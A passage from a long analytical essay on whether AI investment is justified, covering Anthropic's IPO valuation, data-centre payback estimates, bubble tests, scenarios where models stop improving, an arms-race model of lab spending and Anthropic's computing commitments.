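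Investors paid about 20 times the sales run rate in June but 18 or 19 times at the November offer price, because sales had grown faster than the valuation.

According to Rolfes, Anthropic expected computing to take 56 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter, but it took only 48. His assumption about free cash flow is harder to meet. If computing takes 50 to 60 cents and free cash flow 30 to 35, only 10 to 15 cents are left for salaries, sales, taxes and the share of the price that cloud marketplaces keep. In the second quarter, costs other than computing took roughly 33 cents, even without counting pay in shares. Anthropic's free cash flow in the first half was about $3.4 billion, or 21% of revenue. A much larger company could spread its salaries over more sales, but at a margin of 20% the offer price would require nearly $1 trillion of revenue.

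Rolfes's method is also too strict in assuming that growth falls to 3% in 2031, which is unlikely for a company that grows by 70% a year until 2030. If free cash flow grew by 20% a year for five years after 2030, the company would need free cash flow of only about $100 billion in 2030 to justify the offer price. That would mean revenue of $290 billion to $340 billion, or growth of 42–48% a year from today. Using a required return of 10% instead of 12% would also lower the 2030 target by about a quarter.

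In June, Rolfes valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion in his base case and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in his most optimistic case. The offer price is near the top of what he then considered possible, although Anthropic's sales have grown quickly since.

### Why the price isn't a pure forecast

Anthropic's share price has moved too much for each change to reflect new expectations about 2030. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at over $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the shares then fell to about $82 and rose above $110 within a week. By the method above, that rise added almost $200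 billion to the revenue Anthropic needs in 2030. It came around the time Anthropic joined a large-cap index, and funds that track an index have to buy its members regardless of their prospects.

Anthropic sold only about 1.4 billion shares in the listing, or 8% of the fully diluted total, and their buyers set the price for all the others. Wang and Chen describe an old result in finance that optimists can set the price of an asset when pessimists have no easy way to bet against it. Some buyers also had other reasons to invest. Nvidia, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and three other companies in the chip industry paid $26 billion for shares in a private sale at the offer price, and several of them sell chips or computing that Anthropic uses.

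### Does that revenue require better models?

A reverse valuation gives the revenue Anthropic would need, which it could reach by selling better models or by selling today's models to more people. If customers pay AI companies 20 cents for every dollar that AI saves them, Anthropic's customers would have to save $3 trillion a year to bring it $600 billion of revenue. That equals the total US earnings in the 44 occupations that the GDPval benchmark covers. If customers paid 50 cents per dollar saved, the savings would have to be $1.2 trillion. Anthropic sells worldwide, so neither figure is impossible, but today's models aren't close to saving that much without people checking most of their work.

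Competition is a stronger reason to think that Anthropic's share price assumes better models. In 2026, open-weight models were probably three to nine months behind the best closed models in agent work. If Anthropic stopped improving and its rivals didn't, customers could soon buy the same work for much less, and Anthropic couldn't keep 30% of its revenue as free cash flow. Its share price therefore assumes that its models will improve enough to stay ahead of cheaper ones for years, which is a much weaker assumption than human-level AI.

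### Prices that rest on profits and prices that rest on growth

If a company's profit never changed, investors who want a 10% yearly return would pay ten times its yearly profit for the company. Any higher price is a payment for expected growth.

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit was 15% of its $17.0 billion third-quarter revenue, or about $10 billion a year. Without growth, that profit would make the company worth $100 billion, only 7% of its value at the offer price. Even if Anthropic kept 35% of its $81 billion revenue run rate as profit, it would be worth about $280 billion without growth, or 19% of its value at the offer price. More than four-fifths of the price therefore depends on growth.

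The cloud giants are very different. *Is There an AI Bubble?* lists March 2026 market values for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that total $10.7 trillion. The Goldman Sachs estimate behind Ben Snider's $1 trillion profit target has analysts expecting the big technology companies to earn about $450 billion in 2026. If that covers roughly the same companies, their profits without growth are worth $4.5 trillion at ten times earnings, or about 40% of their market value. Much of the other 60% would have been there without AI, because advertising and online shopping are also growing.

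Prices look more alike when we compare them with sales.

| Company | Value | Recent sales, as a yearly rate | Value divided by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.49 trillion (March) | $326 billion | 14 |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $81 billion | 18–19 |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (latest target) | about $50 billion | 25 |

Nvidia already turns a large share of its sales into profit. Anthropic is close to breaking even, while OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's in the latest quarter. OpenAI's annualised revenue also had not grown for two months as of the end of November, so its target price depends most on improvement. Nvidia's sales figures are from Wang and Chen, and OpenAI's figures are from EconoTimes.

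Present profits can be fragile too. Nvidia earns its money from companies that are building data centres because they expect AI sales to grow. Wang and Chen warn that a strong chip maker can still be overpriced if investors assume that a shortage will last. Customers may order twice as many chips as they need during a shortage and stop ordering when it ends. Some of the cloud giants' reported profits came from the rising value of their shares in Anthropic. An investor who buys Nvidia or Amazon for its present profits is therefore partly betting on the AI labs.

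### Cahn's argument about human-level AI

Companies' spending is also evidence of what they expect. Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that the "market-implied" probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the chance that would make the spending on data centres reasonable, was moving away from the "science-implied" probability that researchers would give. Companies were discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts, while well-known researchers were becoming more cautious. He cited Ilya Sutskever's remark that one main way of training models was running out, and Andrej Karpathy's forecast of "a decade of agents".

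Cahn thought Microsoft and Amazon were mainly trying to sell existing AI to more customers, and that Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave were betting on AGI. He also suggested that the rush could delay AGI if it required a new scientific idea, because the labs were hiring researchers away from universities and putting nearly everything into a single approach.

Cahn invests in start-ups for Sequoia, so he has money at stake, but it isn't obvious which answer would benefit him. Overbuilding would hurt the value of AI investments in general but make computing cheaper for start-ups that buy it.

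A simple calculation shows what his inference depends on. Suppose a data centre costs K, will earn N (in today's money) without AGI, and will earn A with it. The investment breaks even if the probability of AGI is

p = (K − N) / (A − N).

If a data centre costs $100 million and would earn $60 million without AGI and $300 million with it, investors need a 17% chance of AGI to break even. If it would earn $90 million without AGI, they need less than 5%, and at $100 million they need none. The market-implied probability of AGI therefore depends mainly on how much ordinary AI products earn, and nobody can infer it from the spending alone.

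Ordinary AI products now earn far more than when Cahn wrote. He put ChatGPT's revenue at over $12 billion a year and Anthropic's at over $5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic now bring in about $130 billion a year between them, nearly eight times as much, while the largest companies' capital spending has roughly doubled. His statement that model progress had "tapered off" is also out of date. For example, the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between October 2025 and mid-2026, though better test conditions explain some of the gain.

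It is also hard to say what scientists think. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) quotes two forecasts that differ by almost 20 years. In a survey published in 2024, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In March 2026, the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2028. Someone who believes the second forecast would see no gap between the market's expectations and the science.

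Cahn's argument works best for the largest proposals. At the costs Wachter and Wachter quote, about $12.5 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost between $3 trillion and $10 trillion. But proposals are weak evidence of what investors believe, because companies can cancel them.

### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter, one an economist at the Wharton School and the other at the investment firm Point72, infer a less dramatic expectation from the same spending. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), they estimate that AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive for companies to invest this much without losing money.

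In their model, the economy has an AI sector and a sector for everything else. Each produces

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α,

where z is productivity, K is capital (such as data centres and chips), and α is one-third. Companies add capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors want. In this model, the best amount of capital is proportional to z, so if AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, companies want 2.7 times as many data centres.

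The calculation then has three steps.

1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment lasts four years and they were only replacing what wore out, they had four times that much capital, or $620 billion.
2. Their investment from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, including forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027.
3. If productivity rises by a factor of m, the companies expand their capital from $620 billion to m times that amount, and they replace a quarter of it each year. The total matches $2,452 billion when m = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69.

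At that value, the companies' capital grows to about $1.67 trillion, and the AI sector's output rises from about $870 billion a year to $2.3 trillion. That increase of nearly $1.5 trillion is close to the $1.6 trillion of yearly revenue that the payback calculation requires once $730 billion a year of spending has built up. The two results are close partly because both methods assume that the investment pays off.

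The factor of 2.7 applies only to the AI sector. It would make the whole economy about 5% larger by 2030, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated from a study of individual tasks that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra economic output by 2030 | AI sector's share of the economy |
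|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The current spending requires only the jump in the first row. In the model, that jump has already happened, and companies are still building the data centres to use it. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than estimating them from spending or prices.

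The estimate for the years after 2030 uses share prices. In May 2026, dividends were 1.06% of the price of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If investors want a return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of another 2.7-fold jump would produce that growth. By this reading, share prices reflect some chance of much better models, though not soon. But the calculation attributes all the expected growth to AI and leaves out the cash that companies return to shareholders through buybacks. If total payments to shareholders were 2.5% of the price, the implied chance would be about 3%.

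The factor of 2.7 depends on the assumptions. It falls to 2.3 if the equipment lasts six years, rises to 3.0 if it lasts three, and falls to 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matches 2026. For individual companies, the same method gives 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle's technology is very unlikely to be three times as good as Amazon's, so the difference probably reflects how hard each company is trying to gain market share.

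Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the most serious weaknesses in their result. Managers may be too optimistic, as they were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also invest as if it will win most of the market, so that together they build more than they can use. If companies already expect further jumps, some of the spending is preparation for those, so the first jump was smaller than the total spending implies. The result therefore shows what managers must believe if they are acting sensibly, but it can't show whether those beliefs are right.

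### Statistical tests for bubbles

Some economists look for bubbles in the movement of prices. Wang and Chen explain the theory behind this. People will hold an overpriced share only if they expect the overpriced part to grow as fast as any other investment, so a bubble of $10 must become $11 after a year at 10%, then $12.10, and so on. A price with a growing bubble in it should therefore accelerate. The usual tests estimate δ in

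price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + noise.

If δ is 1, the price moves randomly. If δ is above 1, price increases tend to lead to further increases, and the test indicates a possible bubble.

Wang and Chen review these methods without running them, but *Is There an AI Bubble?* applies them to 12 large technology and chip stocks. The older version of the test found bubbles in 11 of them between 2022 and 2026, but it mistakes periods of unusually large price swings for bubbles. A version that allows for such swings found bubbles in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. The episodes in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still going on when the data ended. The test found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole. It has a 10% false-alarm rate, so chance alone would produce about one false alarm among 12 stocks.

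Nvidia's result shows that a bubble signal can be of little use to an investor. According to the test, Nvidia's shares were in a bubble from November 2023 to September 2024. They reached $147 in November 2024, two months after the bubble supposedly ended. The price increase had stopped accelerating, but nobody had lost money by ignoring the signal and holding the shares until then.

An alarm may also reflect real improvements in a company's prospects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets in which a new technology raised profits for a while and no bubble existed. A widely used test still reported a bubble in at least 93% of the simulations, when it should have done so in 5%. They then estimated how the Nasdaq moved with productivity, patents and investment in information technology from 2006 to 2019, and used this relationship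 to predict prices from 2020 to 2025. Actual prices were about 17% below the prediction on average, and the price movements it didn't explain showed no sign of a bubble. The same method did find a bubble in the dot-com boom, from December 1999 to March 2000.

Chen and colleagues' adjustment can count overinvestment in AI as a reason for higher share prices. In their estimates, 10% more investment in information technology justifies a Nasdaq about 23% higher, even if companies are building too many data centres. They acknowledge that overinvestment can hide a bubble in this way, so they treat a finding of "no bubble" as weaker evidence than a finding of one. Leaving out the investment data didn't change their finding of no bubble in the index. However, Tesla and Apple still showed signs of a bubble.

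| Method | What it looks for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cash flow | A price above the value of expected profits | Small changes in assumed margins or growth change the answer |
| Standard tests for accelerating prices | δ above 1 | Profits that accelerate look the same as a bubble |
| Version that allows for price swings | The same, with fewer false alarms | Can find only one bubble per stock |
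| Version adjusted for technology | Acceleration that technology doesn't explain | Overinvestment counts as technology |
| Log-periodic models | Faster-than-exponential growth with ever quicker oscillations | Results depend on the period chosen |
| Measures of hype | News, searches and social media growing faster than profits | Attention may reflect real news |

Wang and Chen also cite evidence from past industry booms that sharp price rises make a crash more likely but don't reliably lead to low average returns. None of these price tests yet works for Anthropic, whose shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December, or for OpenAI, which has no daily share price.

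## What would happen to the investment if models stopped improving?

Spending plans and share prices already reflect expectations of better models, so they don't show how much today's models could earn on their own. It helps to imagine a plateau, in which models stop improving now but companies keep adopting the existing ones.

Nothing suggests that a plateau has begun. Models are still improving quickly, as the rise in agents' scores on office benchmarks during 2026 shows.

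A plateau in early 2025 would have been very bad for investors. In *A generational infrastructure buildout might hinge on AI agents*, Long (2025) of Goldman Sachs calculated that an average ChatGPT answer was worth about half a cent at the prices of the time. If people asked chatbots as many questions as they asked search engines, about 5 trillion a year, the labs would take in $27 billion a year from chatbots. By the payback calculation, the largest operators' 2025 spending requires about $180 billion of revenue a year. Long also thought the cost of computing those answers could fall another thousandfold in ten years, which would leave many data centres idle. Long concluded that the investment depended on agents, which at the time needed a person's help after a few minutes.

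Agents then improved enough for companies to pay for them, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now bring in about $130 billion a year. Better models therefore saved the investments made in 2025. If models stopped improving today, they would be much more capable than if they had stopped in 2025, so the return on investment has to be recalculated.

### What frozen models could earn

Most of the value of current models comes from work that someone would otherwise be paid to do. The yearly revenue of AI sellers is then roughly

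revenue = wage bill × share of work where models are good enough × share of firms using them for it × saving on that work × part of the saving paid to sellers.

The start-up Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI, estimated total pay at around $18 trillion a year in the United States and around $60 trillion worldwide, in an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*. These are round numbers, not official statistics, and the company benefits if the market looks large. The low value in the table counts only the United States, the middle value adds $12 trillion for other rich countries, and the high value counts the whole world.

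Workers in the 44 occupations in OpenAI's GDPval benchmark earn about $3 trillion a year, a sixth of all American earnings. The low value assumes that models are good enough to do half of that work and nothing else. The middle value assumes they are good enough to do work worth about $3 trillion a year, and the high value assumes about $6 trillion.

About 30% of American workers were in firms that used AI at the end of 2025. The high value for adoption, 80%, is the share of mechanical power that electricity supplied after three decades. The values for the saving come from GDPval, where GPT-5 cut the cost of an average task by 15% and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 60%.

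The share of the saving that goes to sellers varies the most. In the earlier comparison of two models, the frontier model cost $3. Before subtracting that price, it saved $35 on the $50 task, so the seller received 9% of the saving. On the $10 task it saved $8, so the seller received 38%. Open-weight models sell for about 13 cents for each dollar charged for a comparable closed model. At that price, a seller who now gets 40% of the saving would get about 5%.

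| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Revenue if only this factor is low or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | $18 trillion | $30 trillion | $60 trillion | $90 billion or $300 billion |
| Share of work where models are good enough | 8% | 17% | 33% | $75 billion or $300 billion |
| Share of firms using them for it | 30% | 50% | 80% | $90 billion or $240 billion |
| Saving on that work | 15% | 30% | 60% | $75 billion or $300 billion |
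| Part of the saving paid to sellers | 5% | 20% | 40% | $38 billion or $300 billion |

With every factor at its middle value, AI sellers would earn about $150 billion a year. They would earn $3 billion if every factor were low and $3.8 trillion if every factor were high. Neither extreme is believable, because the labs already earn about 40 times the lowest figure, and the highest is two and a half times what businesses outside China spend on software each year. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts that spending at almost $1.5 trillion, citing the analyst Ben Bajarin.

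The five factors are unlikely to all be low or all be high. If they vary independently, the usual rule for combining errors in a product gives a range of about $20 billion to $600 billion, and sellers' share of the saving accounts for about 40% of the uncertainty. But the factors are linked. Firms will use AI first for the tasks where it saves the most, so the average saving falls as they extend it to more of their work. Lower model prices reduce sellers' share but also lead more firms to buy.

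Applied to the present, with 30% of firms and middle values for everything else, the formula gives $90 billion, less than the $130 billion that the two labs bring in. Some of their revenue is unrelated to saved wages. For example, consumers pay for chatbots at home, and companies use coding agents to write software they would never have paid a programmer to write. Companies may also be paying for AI that saves them little, and that revenue could disappear during a plateau.

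### Would that be enough?

A year of data centre spending at the 2026 rate requires about $320 billion of annual revenue, and the middle estimate is less than half of that. Raising any one of the five factors to its high value is not enough, since four of them give $300 billion and the other gives $240 billion. Raising any two gives at least $480 billion, which is enough and would also roughly cover the $380 billion to $500 billion required by 2025 and 2026 spending combined.

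The revenue needed to justify the investment depends on how quickly companies notice the plateau. If they stopped building at once, they would need only enough to cover what they had already built. If they first spent the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect for 2027, they would need about $480 billion more in annual revenue. If they kept building at the 2026 rate, the required revenue would reach about $1.6 trillion, which is unattainable unless nearly every factor is high. Cahn's argument that only human-level AI could justify the largest plans is strongest in this last case.

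Revenue would also change during the plateau. Use could spread from 30% of firms to 80%, which would raise revenue from $130 billion to about $350 billion if nothing else changed. But cheaper models would catch up and reduce the share of the savings that sellers keep. With 80% of firms using AI, revenue would be about $170 billion if that share fell by half. If it fell to a quarter of its current level, revenue would be about $90 billion, less than the labs earn now, although far more companies would be using AI and saving money with it.

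Customers could spend much more if they saw a reason to. Half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried reports that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, so spending ten times as much would still be under 1%.

### Could today's methods automate office work?

The estimate assumes that the share of work models can do stays fixed. Labs could still raise that share by training models with existing methods on more examples of office work. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued that existing methods would be enough to automate white-collar work given enough of the right data. Bricken said that even if progress stalled completely, we should expect automation within about five years because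 the work is so valuable and the data so easy to collect.

They have reinforcement learning in mind. A lab builds a practice version of a task, such as a fake accounting system with a set of invoices to enter. The model attempts the task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Mechanize was founded to sell these practice environments.

Building environments for an occupation and training a model on them could be a good investment if the method works. Total pay in the United States averages about $70 billion a year for each occupation in GDPval. If the environments and training cost $1 billion for one occupation, a lab could recover the money in a year by collecting 1.5% of that occupation's pay.

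Patel disagreed soon after the interview. He argued that employees are valuable mainly because they learn on the job. They pick up how a company works, notice their own mistakes and improve over months, while a language model starts each session with the same abilities it had in the last one. He compared teaching a model a job to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try once, sending them away and giving written notes to the next beginner.

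Letting the model keep notes helps, but Patel expects that to be unreliable outside software engineering. Most of what matters in software engineering is already written down, but even there he found that Anthropic's Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary of their earlier conversation had left out the reason for the improvement. He guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped.

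A quarter of white-collar jobs is still a large market. A quarter of the pay in just the occupations GDPval covers is $750 billion a year, and AI sellers who received 20% of that would earn $150 billion, the same as the middle estimate. So even if Patel is right that models can't replace most office workers, the investment could still come close to paying off.

Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, agreed that the ability to keep learning matters but was less sceptical about many of the obstacles. Patel later noted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that labs were buying environments to teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that they wouldn't need to teach each program in advance if they were close to a model that learns like a person. He said he was moderately pessimistic about the short term and extremely optimistic about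 the long term.

Progress in 2026 fits Bricken's view better than Patel's early scepticism. Agents became useful enough to sell on a large scale, although models still don't learn permanently from each customer's work. But the benchmarks that show the biggest gains give the model all its instructions at the start, so they don't test the knowledge that Patel says an employee builds up. A fairer test would compare how much an agent and a new employee improve over six months in the same office.

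Practice environments also need a way to score the result, which is easy for an invoice and hard for a business strategy. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended work, agents wrote AI research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. If the gap persists, more data would mainly improve models at work they can already almost do, such as processing claims, and the share of work in the estimate would rise towards 33% but not far beyond it.

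A plateau could mean that models stop changing, in which case labs can stop training. It could also mean that only the methods stop improving, as in Bricken's argument. Labs would then keep paying for training data and computing for one occupation after another, and data-centre owners would keep much of their business.

### How fast customers can change

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will. For example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but a drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. To shorten such delays, they want research on how institutions could test drugs faster without making them less safe.

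*What will be left for us to work on?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. The later piece separates the ability of models from the products companies build on them and from people's slow adoption of those products. If models stopped improving, product development and adoption would continue. Software companies could still build better tools around an existing model, much as better instructions and tools raised GPT-5's score on GDPval.

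If AI revenue depends mainly on how fast organisations adopt the technology, a plateau would cost AI sellers little at first, because most customers are still far from using everything that models can do. But faster progress wouldn't bring revenue forward much either, which is bad for owners of chips that lose value quickly. The share of American workplaces using AI grew by about seven percentage points in the past year, to 25%. At that pace, it would reach 80% in about 2034. Chips bought in 2026 will reach the end of their life by 2032, even if they last six years.

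The customers who spend the most have moved much faster than that. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models seem to trigger its growth. The figure overstates how much customers need the improvements, since many would have kept using the older model if Anthropic hadn't offered a newer one. Still, Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year while the share of workplaces using AI rose by less than half. Better models probably raise spending quickly among software developers and other heavy users, while organisational change matters more for everyone else. A plateau would therefore hurt revenue most among the customers who currently spend the most.

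### If every lab stopped at once

Labs spend a lot of money on making the next model, and they could stop if models stopped improving. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Serving customers took about 15 cents of each dollar in the first half of the year, so training and research took roughly 33 cents. The table shows what would happen to $100 of Anthropic's revenue if it stopped training and customers kept using the same number of tokens.

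| | Today | Plateau, same prices | Plateau, prices a third lower | Plateau, open-model prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay | $100 | $100 | $67 | $13 |
| Computing to serve them | $15 | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Computing for training and research | $33 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Other costs | $33 | $33 | $33 | $33 |
| Anthropic's adjusted profit | $19 | $52 | $19 | −$35 |

If models stopped improving and prices held, Anthropic's profit would nearly triple. It could cut prices by a third and still earn as much as today. But if an open model did the same work, customers would have little reason to pay Anthropic more than that model's price of $13. That wouldn't cover the $15 of computing, so Anthropic would lose money even after dismissing most of its researchers.

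If the best models stopped improving, open-weight models, which probably trail them by three to nine months in agent work, could catch up within a year. Some customers would stay anyway, because they trust their current provider or have built their work around its products. Open-model developers might also slow down without newer models to distil from. High profits would therefore last for some time, but nobody could count on them for the four or five years it takes to repay a data centre.

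Owners of data centres would be worse off from the start. For each $100 that customers pay Anthropic, the owners now receive $48 for computing, but they would receive only $15 if Anthropic stopped training models. Customers would have to use more than three times as many tokens to make up the difference. Use would have to grow even faster because engineers would keep finding ways to run the same model on fewer chips, as they have for years.

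Contracts would delay any cut in spending. Fried reports that Anthropic has $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Spread evenly over eight years, the commitments would come to about $80 billion a year, as much as Anthropic's entire revenue run rate. Anthropic would be paying for computers it no longer needed for training. It could avoid some of the cost. For example, its deal with SpaceX could cost $120.5 billion through 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

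### If one lab stopped alone

A lab that stopped training while its rivals continued would save the same $33, but it would fall behind the best models and lose its lead over the cheap ones. Customers who moved to the newest Claude within six months could move to a rival's model just as quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued. He was talking about safety, but the same reasoning applies to the business. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

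Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for models to keep improving, in which the company must "close the loop" or lose to its rivals. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes closing the loop as a future stage in which agents can build and train new models themselves. The company has already moved partway there. Its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic adds that misbehaving models could damage that work.

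Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there doesn't show how likely the danger is. Anthropic also has a reason to present heavy research spending as unavoidable. But the warning fits what happened in the third quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed after customers began to prefer some of its rivals' models.

### An arms race between labs

Economists call this an arms race. Each competitor spends to get ahead, the others match it, and everyone ends up with higher costs and in about the same position. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (Kuhle, 2026) mainly models people who pay for education to compete for high salaries, and applies the model by analogy to companies that pay to train AI.

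In his model, a competitor with skill y earns

A × e^(c × y),

where A and c describe the technology. Earnings grow exponentially with skill, so the next point of skill is always worth more than the last. Spending more raises a competitor's expected skill, but luck also affects the result. In the simplest version, expected skill is the logarithm of the amount spent. If c is below 1, there is a best amount to spend, and a company that spends it will on average earn 1/c for each dollar. The company in the middle of the ranking earns less,

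(1/c) × e^(−c²σ²/2),

where σ measures how much luck matters. Kuhle shows that when c is close to 1, more than half of competitors fail to earn back what they spent. For illustration, if c = 0.9 and σ = 1, the average company gets back $1.11 for each dollar, while the middle one gets back 74 cents. About 63% of companies lose money, and a few winners earn enough to pull up the average. Every company was still right to invest, given what it knew beforehand. If c is above 1, there is no best amount, and each company spends as much as it can borrow.

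A second version adds earnings that come only from being better than competitors, as when most users choose whichever chatbot is slightly ahead. Kuhle uses α for the share of the reward that depends on a company's own skill, while the rest depends on beating the average. Suppose α is 0.3 and a lab could raise its sales by 10% if it alone improved. If all its rivals improve by the same amount, its sales rise by only about 3%. Each lab bases its spending on the 10% gain, but the industry as a whole gains only about 3%, so together the labs spend too much.

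As evidence, Kuhle points out that Google had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026, so it was under pressure to borrow. But a company would also borrow if its data centres were full and customers were waiting, as Amazon's chief executive says they are. The cloud giants spend most of their money on computing that they can rent to anyone, including the winner of the race, so they risk less than a lab that spends the same amount on training one model. Kuhle doesn't estimate c, σ or α for AI companies, so the 63% is only an illustration.

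In the model, a plateau could be good for the industry but terrible for a lab that reached one alone. If spending no longer improved any lab's models, every lab would have a reason to stop spending at the same time, and none would lose sales to a better rival. As long as spending still improves models, a lab has to pay for the next one even if it believes today's are good enough for its customers.

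## Could investors lose even if the models are good enough?

Investors can lose money on useful models if customers take too long to start paying. Companies order chips and buildings years ahead, but their customers spend more only as they reorganise their work, and the chips lose value in the meantime.

### Money that arrives too late

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. By the payback formula, the equipment must bring in $26.4 billion a year after running costs. Suppose customers eventually pay that much, as the company forecast, but only in the fifth year, when the equipment wears out. They pay 20% of it in the first year, 40% in the second and so on. The company then receives about $79 billion in total, less than it spent. Allowing for the delay at 10% a year, that money was worth only $56 billion when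 the company bought the equipment, so investors lose 44%.

Higher interest rates would hurt investors much less in this example. If investors wanted a 12% return instead of 10%, the equipment would have to bring in $27.7 billion a year, only 5% more.

Customers had reasons to limit their AI spending in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling companies' concern about AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports, but Anthropic can't easily cancel its computing contracts.

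Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this dilemma at a conference in December 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic orders too little computing, customers go to its rivals. If it orders too much, its revenue may not cover the bill. Amodei said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

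### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $901 billion. The totals differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts during the autumn and reporters counted different things.

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story from late September, drew on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The $518 billion is the sum of six suppliers' deals:

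- Google, $111.1 billion
- Amazon, $110 billion
- Microsoft, $31.4 billion
- equipment leases related to the chip designer Broadcom, $161.2 billion
- Elon Musk's xAI, up to $84.5 billion
- the chip maker AMD, over $20 billion

Anthropic told investors that about 80% of the total either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The first four deals add up to $414 billion, which is almost exactly 80%.

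Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the public filing of October 26, 70% of them non-cancellable. That is close to the $637 billion that Fried found. A week later, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in total purchase and lease commitments, including leases that hadn't started and deals signed since the end of September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this came with termination rights or conditions that suppliers had to meet first.

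| Version of the filing | Total | Hardest part to escape | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, September | $518 billion | $414 billion | Six suppliers |
| October 26, Tully's count | $630 billion | $441 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| November 2 | $895 billion | up to $682 billion | All purchases and leases, including recent deals |
| November 10 | $901 billion | – | The same, updated |

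Two other published figures include money that isn't yet a fixed commitment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts $417 billion of signed deals plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic leaves that capacity out of its $895 billion because the contracts set no dollar amount. The Wall Street Journal's $750 billion figure included deals still under negotiation, according to *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

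A contract's size is a poor guide to how binding it is. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, at $1.25 billion a month. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could get out for about $3.75 billion, or 8% of the total. SpaceX could take the computers back on the same notice.

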